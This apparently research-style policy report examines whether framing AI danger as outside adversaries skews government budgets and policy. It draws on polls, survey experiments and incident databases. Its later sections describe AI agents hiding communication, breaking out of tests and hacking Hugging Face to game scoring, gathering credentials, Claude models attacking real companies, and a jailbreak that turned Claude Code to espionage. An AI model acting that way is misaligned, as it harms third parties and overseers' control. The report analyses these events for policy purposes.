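Actual spending can differ from announced budgets. DSIT warned that its plans were a guide and might not match the final accounts. UK Research and Innovation helps fund the Alignment Project, so adding the project's £27 million to UK Research and Innovation's budget would count some money twice. The European Commission expects to hire about 40 contract staff for AI Office enforcement in 2027, but only if the EU's budget allows it (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026).

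How the AI Office's safety staff divide their time between weapons and loss of control can matter more than how the Commission divided the tender, but no budget records it. The office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. At an assumed €100,000 a year each, the unit's staff would cost at least €4 million a year, while the whole tender comes to about €3 million a year over three years.

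Spending is a poor measure of influence, because some inexpensive work is widely useful. DSIT paid £720,000 for the delivery of the 2025/26 International AI Safety Report, according to the contract notice, *International Resource* (DSIT, 2025). That is about 1% of AISI's annual budget, and the report covers both misuse and loss of control, so it serves as a safeguard against both.

Classified spending is the largest gap in the published figures. They include neither the cost of the NSA's hacking test under Trump's June order nor the cost of British intelligence staff's work on AI. Spy agencies mainly watch hostile people, so their hidden budgets probably contain more outsider-directed and two-purpose work than system-directed work. In a June memorandum, however, Trump told the same agencies to research controllable AI, which makes that less certain. On balance, the published figures probably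 overstate the system-directed share, above all in the United States.

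## What survey experiments and polls show about framing

Budgets, remits and laws changed in the same years as official language, but so did governments, AI models and public finances. Of the evidence on adversary framing, only randomized experiments can separate the effect of a frame from these other influences. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages about AI, ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in politics, age and everything else.

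Suppose 500 people read that a hostile state used AI to shut down a power grid, and 500 others read that an AI system shut the grid down by mistake. If 50% of the first group and 58% of the second support compulsory tests, the 8-point difference probably comes from the article they read, because chance rarely produces a gap of more than about 6 points between groups of that size.

Survey experiments leave out most of what happens inside a government. Participants are usually members of the public who read a message once and answer questions minutes later. Officials hear about enemies for years, work under a legal mandate and answer to a minister. A message might therefore influence a ministry without changing voters' views, and any effect on voters might fade before anyone drafts a law.

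### An early experiment on the race with China

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an experiment on 2,000 Americans. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others each read one of three short news articles.

| Article | Argument | Person quoted |
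|---|---|---|
| Pro-nationalist | America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk |
| One common humanity | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Stephen Hawking, on using AI for the good of all |

Participants then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even at the cost of some American advantages.

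Only the article on the risks of an arms race clearly changed opinions. Zhang and Dafoe estimated that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The pro-nationalist article, the closest of the three to adversary framing, had little effect on either answer. The article quoting Hawking also warned of a catastrophic war but did not change opinions much either, so the wording or the messenger must have mattered as well as the danger.

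People did not treat the two policies as rivals. On average they weakly agreed with both, and the correlation between their answers was −0.05, so a person's view of one policy barely predicted their view of the other. The correlation was strongest among readers of the article on arms race risks, but it was still only −0.12, according to the appendix, *Additional data analysis results*.

The experiment counts mildly against the claim, since an appeal to stay ahead of China did not noticeably turn people against common safety standards. But the control group had also read about an arms race, so Zhang and Dafoe could not measure the effect of naming a rival for the first time. With about 500 people in each group, they could also have missed small effects.

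The same survey suggests that the public already took attackers more seriously than malfunctions. Participants rated 13 problems on how likely each was to affect many Americans and how important it was to manage. On the two measures combined, cyberattacks ranked fourth, with an average likelihood of 66%, and critical AI system failures ranked last, with 55%. Politicians who talk about hackers may therefore be following public opinion as much as shaping it.

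*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a much smaller pilot with 42 participants, had a similar result to the arms race article. After a scenario about an AI-driven national conflict, the estimated chance that America and China would at some point agree to a robust pause in AI development rose from 13% to 19%. The sample is too small to prove much, and forecasting cooperation is not the same as supporting it.

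### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI safety campaigns say that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI causes now. The claim about adversaries similarly holds that talk of one danger pushes another out of view. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance.

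The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

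The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What people rated | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
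| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The best evidence for distraction is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study.

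Hoes and Gilardi did not test adversary framing, and their result may not carry over to it. In the existential story, AI could escape human control, so the danger comes from the AI system itself. Readers who accept this may well think worse of AI in general, which would explain why the first study also found a rise in perceived immediate harms. A story about terrorists puts the blame on people instead, so its readers could conclude that AI is safe when honest people use it and lose interest in testing how the systems behave.

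Participants could also rate every danger 9 out of 10, whereas a minister with a fixed budget has to choose which dangers to prioritize. The experiments therefore weaken the idea that people have a limited amount of concern, but they do not show whether money and staff shift when officials talk about one danger more than another.

Researchers could test this more closely by randomly assigning people to read about a hostile hacker, a malfunctioning AI system or neither, then asking them to divide a fixed sum between safeguards against hackers and safeguards against malfunctions. If the share going to malfunction safeguards typically varies by 20 points around the average, detecting a 5-point change would take about 2 × 7.84 × 20² ÷ 5² ≈ 250 people per group, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The three groups would need only 750 people, a quarter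 of the number in Hoes and Gilardi's smallest study.

### Tests of campaign messages

Campaigners have tested messages that come closer to the contrast between hostile people and faulty systems. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people take action, such as signing a petition. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

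The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and participants chose the most and least compelling. Because they had to choose, they could not rate every message highly, whereas participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could.

Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, appealing mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, and those about existential risk did worst.

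Messages about children did better than messages about weapons or existential risk. Much of the worry about children concerns chatbots that harm the young people who confide in them, which is a system failure with no enemy involved. The test therefore doesn't support the idea that the public needs an enemy before it will act. The weapons messages, which were the most clearly about hostile people, did beat those about existential risk, which includes loss of control, so campaigners choosing only between those two would have a reason to talk about terrorists.

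The scores measure how compelling people found the messages, not which safeguards they would then support. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to rules on testing, audits and liability that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they accept that it could lead to narrow measures such as age limits. Because each theme had three messages, one bad message can also lower a theme's average. Excluding a poorly scoring message about an AI therapist raised the mental health theme's average to neutral.

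The research firm Engagious combined present harms, an escaped model and human misuse in a single script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, in late July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show which lines they liked. Engagious does not name a client or say how many people took part.

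The script began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. In the first round, it then cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about future catastrophe, which persuaded liberals fairly well and conservatives hardly at all. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both groups.

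The story had an advantage over the executives' warnings because the events in it had already happened. It also persuaded people without a human enemy, since the culprit was the model. However, Engagious did not assign people to the two versions at random. Different people heard them weeks apart, and Engagious changed other parts of the script, such as by admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The sample is probably small, and Engagious was trying to find a script that works, so the comparison suggests an effect without measuring it.

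Participants supported six policy measures whether or not they feared a future catastrophe, including a "kill switch", government tests, incident reports and stronger export controls on AI chips. The kill switch is system-directed and the chip controls are outsider-directed, so participants did not see a need to choose between the two kinds of safeguard. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China obtaining chips. Some conservative men also feared that American rules would not bind China, which is the argument companies use against regulation, but most of those men wanted a binding international agreement.

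### Polls on safety and the race with China

A poll can show whether voters would punish a government for choosing safety over speed, and how much the answer depends on the question. But it cannot show that a frame caused an opinion, because all respondents normally hear the same words.

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called it extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, a similar total of 77%. Neither organisation asked what people would give up for the lead. Pew also found that 36% thought China was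 already more advanced and only 12% thought America was, so a politician who warns that China is ahead is telling many voters something they already believe.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive, though more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority also wanted to slow China's AI development. Swartz gives no percentages for these results.

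Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result from a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign. The coalition had an interest in the result because it represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens.

The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that runs its own polls, asked the most detailed questions. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, a week after Trump's order and before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins. The table draws on the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

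| What voters had to judge | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" | 86% | 6% |
| There is "a serious risk of losing control", which Congress should address | 84% | 7% |
| Keeping AI from "America's enemies", rather than giving developers freedom to innovate | 71% | 17% |
| Safety review, rather than helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
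| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government tests for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons | 59% | 23% |

Voters appear to care more about loss of control than about enemies partly because of how the questions were worded. The pollsters included no opposing arguments in the questions about the off switch and loss of control, and people tend to agree with a statement that nobody contradicts. The last two questions included critics' arguments, and support was lower.

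Those last two are a fairer comparison, since both came with objections. Republicans backed the security tests and the general safety review almost equally (65% and 66%), but more Democrats backed the general review (64%) than the security tests (56%). The security wording therefore seems to have won over no extra Republicans and put off some Democrats. The comparison is not a proper experiment, though, because the policies and the objections differed. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also mentions split samples without giving their sizes.

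The question about safety review is a weaker test of the race story than it appears. The pollsters introduced it by saying that some leaders wanted to "stay ahead of foreign competitors", but unlike Change Research, they did not tell voters that reviews might cost America its lead. They also described the risks as cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, so a voter could choose safety review just because they were worried about terrorists.

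Another question comes closest to asking voters to choose between blaming people and regulating systems. One option was to leave AI systems unregulated, in which case "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users". The other was to require developers to build in guardrails, including against bioweapons and against AI "evading human control". Guardrails were chosen by 78% of voters, and 8% chose to hold users alone responsible. The first option was also labelled "No regulation", so some voters may have rejected it because of the label.

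When asked about shared international safety standards, voters heard the argument that such agreements could slow America down "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The standards had 55% support and 26% opposition, the weakest result among the questions that asked voters to support or oppose a single policy. The argument about China may have lowered support, but voters also disagree about international cooperation in general. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate with other countries and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone.

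Voters also support measures aimed at outsiders. In the same AI Policy Institute poll, 64% supported export controls on AI software and hardware. In another institute poll a week later, about two-thirds of 1,023 voters ranked keeping powerful AI from adversaries above faster innovation (*Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 2026). In an earlier institute poll reported by TIME, 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries.

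If there is a trade-off between worrying about adversaries and supporting safeguards against system failure, Republicans are the group most likely to show it. Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters in May for ARI, which lobbies for AI rules. In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 83% were very or somewhat concerned that adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit AI. Two questions later, 89% agreed that there should be safeguards against "uncontrolled AI agents" undermining the economy, so most respondents supported a safeguard against system failure even after being asked about adversaries. But the pollsters had attributed the idea to Trump, speaking on Fox News, and loyalty to him may explain much of the agreement.

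All these majorities leave politicians free to act but put little pressure on them to do so. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A government that neglects system-directed safeguards goes against what most voters say they want, but it loses few votes by doing so.

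### Seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a larger experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint design, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

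People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the proposals' other two features, and it was similar whether the proposals concerned workplaces, policing or warfare. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. People in China also chose safety proposals more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

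In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, Chinese participants preferred national ones, and people in the other five countries favoured international ones. This fits the idea that rivalry makes cooperation harder, but the study did not test the effect of mentioning a rival. It also treated "safety" as a single category, so participants could have had criminals or malfunctions in mind.

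### What national security staff think

None of these experiments recruited officials as a group. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and had no random assignment. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for it.

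When practitioners were asked for the top threats from advanced AI, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. That order fits the claim, since these people spend their careers thinking about enemies. But they did not dismiss loss of control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, given before OpenAI disclosed its model's break-in on 21 July. On nuclear weapons, their greatest fear was an accident rather than an attack.

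## What the incident record shows about causes

Emphasising outside adversaries distorts policy only if the emphasis doesn't match the harm AI causes. Officials who talk mostly about hostile people may be describing what they see. Several organisations collect reports of AI harm, and developers have published accounts of people who abused their models and of models that broke into companies nobody had told them to attack.

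### How the collections record a cause

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and from experts, most of them based on news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to group news reports about the same event. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards (dangers that have not yet done harm). *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks, child safety and health. The themes describe kinds of harm and give little information about who caused it.

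Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) pay more attention to cause. They label incidents using categories from their catalogue of AI risks, the MIT AI Risk Repository. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, their tracker covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The AI Incident Database explains that a language model labels each one by the entity responsible (human, AI or other), by intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and by timing (before or after release). The table shows how the first two labels would probably apply to four cases.

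| Case | Entity | Intent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster makes a fake video of a celebrity | Human | Intentional | Misuse |
| A chatbot invents a discount | AI | Unintentional | System failure |
| An engineer leaves a test machine connected to the internet | Human | Unintentional | Human error |
| AI agents break into a company to cheat on a test | AI | Intentional | System failure |

Because of cases like the last one, the share of intentional incidents is not the same as the share of misuse.

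The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of recorded AI incidents are intentional. The largest category is malicious actors, followed by AI system safety, failures and limitations. In its data, the intentional and human-caused shares both rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. These figures support officials who put misuse first.

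The incident counts give less support to governments' choice of which adversaries to guard against. The vast majority of the malicious-actor incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. Lutnick's remit for CAISI names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Few American policy documents put scammers ahead of spies and terrorists, though the counts would support that order.

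The apparent causes of AI incidents depend on which incidents are selected. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. To find out whether companies had warned investors about the harms, they focused on 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US financial regulator. They classed 796 of these, or 42%, as system failures.

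Allmendinger and colleagues count attacks on AI systems, as well as errors, as "system failures". In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and took over Instagram accounts, including that of the former Obama White House. The researchers classify this as a system failure, although criminals caused the harm by exploiting a fault. Their sample also excludes 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents because they involved no company that files with the regulator. OpenAI is missing, though it is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Fraud committed with a private company's model would therefore often fall outside the sample of 1,901.

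Recorded system failures have increased even though robustness failures make up a falling share of the MIT tracker. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 92 system failures in 2016–19, about 23 a year, and 378 from 2024 to early September 2026, about 140 a year. The two categories are not identical, but the share of failures can fall while their number grows if misuse grows faster.

### What the counts leave out

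Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three quantities: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. In simplified form,

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × chance of a report.

Suppose that scammers and faulty systems each cause 1,000 equally harmful incidents a year. If journalists cover 10% of the scams and 2% of the faults, a database built from their reports will hold 100 scams and 20 faults. Scammers will account for 83% of the entries but only half of the harm.

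Real databases have a bias of this kind because they draw on news stories, which favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or private ones. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated the true numbers at about 2.4 million and 4 million conversations, extrapolating from OpenAI's published figures on its users.

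A rising count of harms can mislead when use is also growing. By the same estimates, conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. Total harm grew even though chatbots became safer per conversation. Both estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's.

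Misuse also goes unrecorded because attackers do not announce themselves and failed attacks rarely reach the news. When Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per attempt, they found the data too poor to tell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists lose interest in incidents as AI becomes routine. The paper treats the second effect as probably much larger.

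The incident record also has a gap before release, when few outsiders can see what a model does. Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT tracker happened then. In July 2026 Anthropic tried to tell three organisations that its models had broken into their systems. It reported that the two it managed to reach had not noticed. No database would have held those cases if the company had not searched its own records and published the result.

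### The evidence on misuse

The best-known case of state-linked hacking with AI dates from September 2025. A China-linked group manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding assistant, into running an espionage campaign against 30 organisations, CircleID reported. The group got past the model's safeguards partly by having it act as a cybersecurity employee. Only a handful of the break-ins succeeded, but 80–90% of the work ran without direct human control. This was misuse because people chose to do harm, although the model carried out most of the individual steps.

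Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. These case studies show that such misuse happens, but not how often. The number of cases in such a report also depends on how hard the company looks, so a developer that doubled its investigation team might report twice as many criminals without any increase in crime. These reports also include harm that the company prevented.

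AI-enabled fraud is the most common form of misuse in the databases, but its scale is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images was well documented, though systematic data on how common and severe such use was remained limited.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, and the possible harm is much greater. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. None of the developers had shown that the models would help. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant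 difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but the trial did not test what a trained biologist could do, or what a novice could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their usual refusals of dangerous requests reduced. The tests ran in an isolated environment without direct internet access. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the instructions told each AI agent to attack a practice target through one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned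 to them began looking for ways to cheat.

Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of bounds and unethical but joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. A few refused. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check the agents were trying to fool.

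OpenAI's description of the event changed as it learned more. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called it an unprecedented cyber incident and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Five weeks later OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot" about dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company also blamed its own precautions, because it had not run its monitoring system on these tests. It estimated that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

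For several days the incident looked like an outside attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, and according to The Decoder, it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had done it. Anyone classifying the case that week would probably have recorded the cause as an unknown hostile person. This mistake matters for more than record-keeping, because safeguards against misuse hindered the defence. Hugging Face's staff first turned to a leading American developer's model for help, but its limits on hacking got in their way, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

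Anthropic's four incidents began with a simpler mistake, a set-up error that left Claude with internet access. In each exercise, the company told Claude to find secret information on a fictional organisation's machine and set no limits on where it could look. It also told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

| Model | What went wrong | How it treated signs that the target was real |
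|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published booby-trapped software, which 15 real systems installed | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company after failing to reach its target | Stopped once it concluded that the company was real |
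| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic at first blamed mainly the set-up. It later tested that explanation by rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 exercise with clearer evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic reported that the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's earlier good behaviour also looked less reliable, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. These results led the company to classify the attacks as misalignment.

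A separate case makes it harder to blame set-up errors alone. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Meta and Google confirmed that their models, too, had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Because four developers were involved, one company's training methods or one contractor's mistake cannot explain all of the break-ins. But in every case, developers were testing hacking, often without the usual filters, and had told the models to attack something. Because of this selection effect, the cases provide little evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would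 do the same. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

### How strong the case for loss of control is

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that combines eight traits. They rated six of the traits weakly plausible, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). They rated self-copying "speculative" because the two available studies disagreed. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested, "weakly implausible" because the evidence leaned against it.

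Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. The two reviews do not flatly contradict each other, because Uuk and colleagues found that their rating on this point depended more than any other on how they scored the studies. More generous scoring could have moved it to weakly plausible. The Anthropic cases complicate this, because the models there mistook the real world for a test.

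None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed gave strong reason to expect the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The break-ins provide some of the missing evidence for reward hacking, since OpenAI's agents attacked a real company to cheat. They are also relevant to the theory behind loss of control, that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and resist interference. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access that might help the group. When staff rebuilt the service that the agents had been abusing, the agents found a way back in the same day.

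These incidents fall short of the danger that Uuk and colleagues had in mind, a system that resists correction with irreversible results. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its cases. OpenAI's staff did not yet understand how large the problem was when they rebuilt the service, so the agents were not defying a determined attempt to stop them.

Uuk and colleagues give another reason, besides the difficulty of staging dangerous situations, why the evidence on loss of control may keep looking weak. Misuse often involves only a person who wants to do harm and a model that helps. Loss of control depends on several traits appearing together, so it is harder to demonstrate even when the danger is comparable. Bengio and colleagues say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people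 unprotected.

### Why past incidents cannot settle the weights

Incident counts are useful for estimating frequent harms. A thousand recorded scams help predict next year's scams, even if the database misses most of them. No database contains an AI-assisted pandemic or a severe loss of control that nobody could stop, but that absence is very little evidence of how likely either one is.

Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people is 1% a year. The expected toll is then 10,000 deaths a year. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected toll is 1,000. The probability of ten years without such an attack is

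0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% in the first case, and 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% in the second.

An official should expect ten years without an incident at either level of risk, although one is ten times the other. The same arithmetic applies to a loss of control that kills a million people. An official who set budgets by the number of past incidents would spend heavily on fraud and nothing on either catastrophe, and would find no past incidents with which to compare the two catastrophes.

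The calculation also assumes a constant yearly chance, which is doubtful for AI. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. The rate could also rise from one model to the next. Uuk and colleagues add that the worst cases of loss of control might be impossible to detect or reverse, so the first clear entry in a database could come too late to be useful.

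Near misses are more informative than a count of disasters because they let investigators check which steps towards a catastrophe have already happened and which precautions failed. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, about one in 23,500. The January case was in a set of transcripts that this search left out. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts, which also covered training and many tests unrelated to hacking, found no further cases as severe. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The staff who dealt with the first outage in July did not know about either.

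## How policy responded after AI systems broke into companies

The summer of 2026 was close to a natural test of whether blaming outsiders for AI harm limits what governments do. Trump's June order had described the danger as "external threats", and within weeks OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious harm that no foreign attacker had directed. If such blame limits governments, their responses would have kept targeting hostile people, whereas officials who mostly follow the evidence would have turned to the behaviour of the models.

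The break-ins are a flawed test because the harm took the form of hacking, so agencies that focus on intruders would respond with better cyber defences whichever explanation is right. A failure that did not resemble an attack, such as a model recommending wrong doses to hospital patients, would have distinguished the two explanations better. The most informative responses are therefore those that address why models break out or whether anyone can stop them.

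| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins |
| August | The White House completes its testing framework and keeps it secret |
| September | Senators negotiate a duty of care; members of Congress introduce the American AI Security Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
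| 4 October | Trump puts the director of national intelligence in charge of an AI task force |
| 7 and 13 October | Senator Maria Cantwell publishes a framework, then writes to the task force with a Republican colleague |
| 19 October | British ministers table an amendment on AI companies to a cyber security bill |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call |
| November | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation to slow frontier development; an unsigned framework proposes hazard levels for AI |

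None of the federal bills or proposals had become law by early December.

### What members of Congress proposed

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

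The safeguard targets AI systems, but security officials would run it. The homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown. CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. It could write those rules broadly or limit them to models with obvious military uses.

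A kill switch also helps only after somebody notices a problem. For several days in July, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, so an official with the power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to call.

On the same day, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of these safeguards serve two purposes.

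The break-ins did not inspire the bill. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had circulated a draft national framework by 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that day that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But in August Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat from Virginia, sought to add language on containing models because of what had happened at Hugging Face, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

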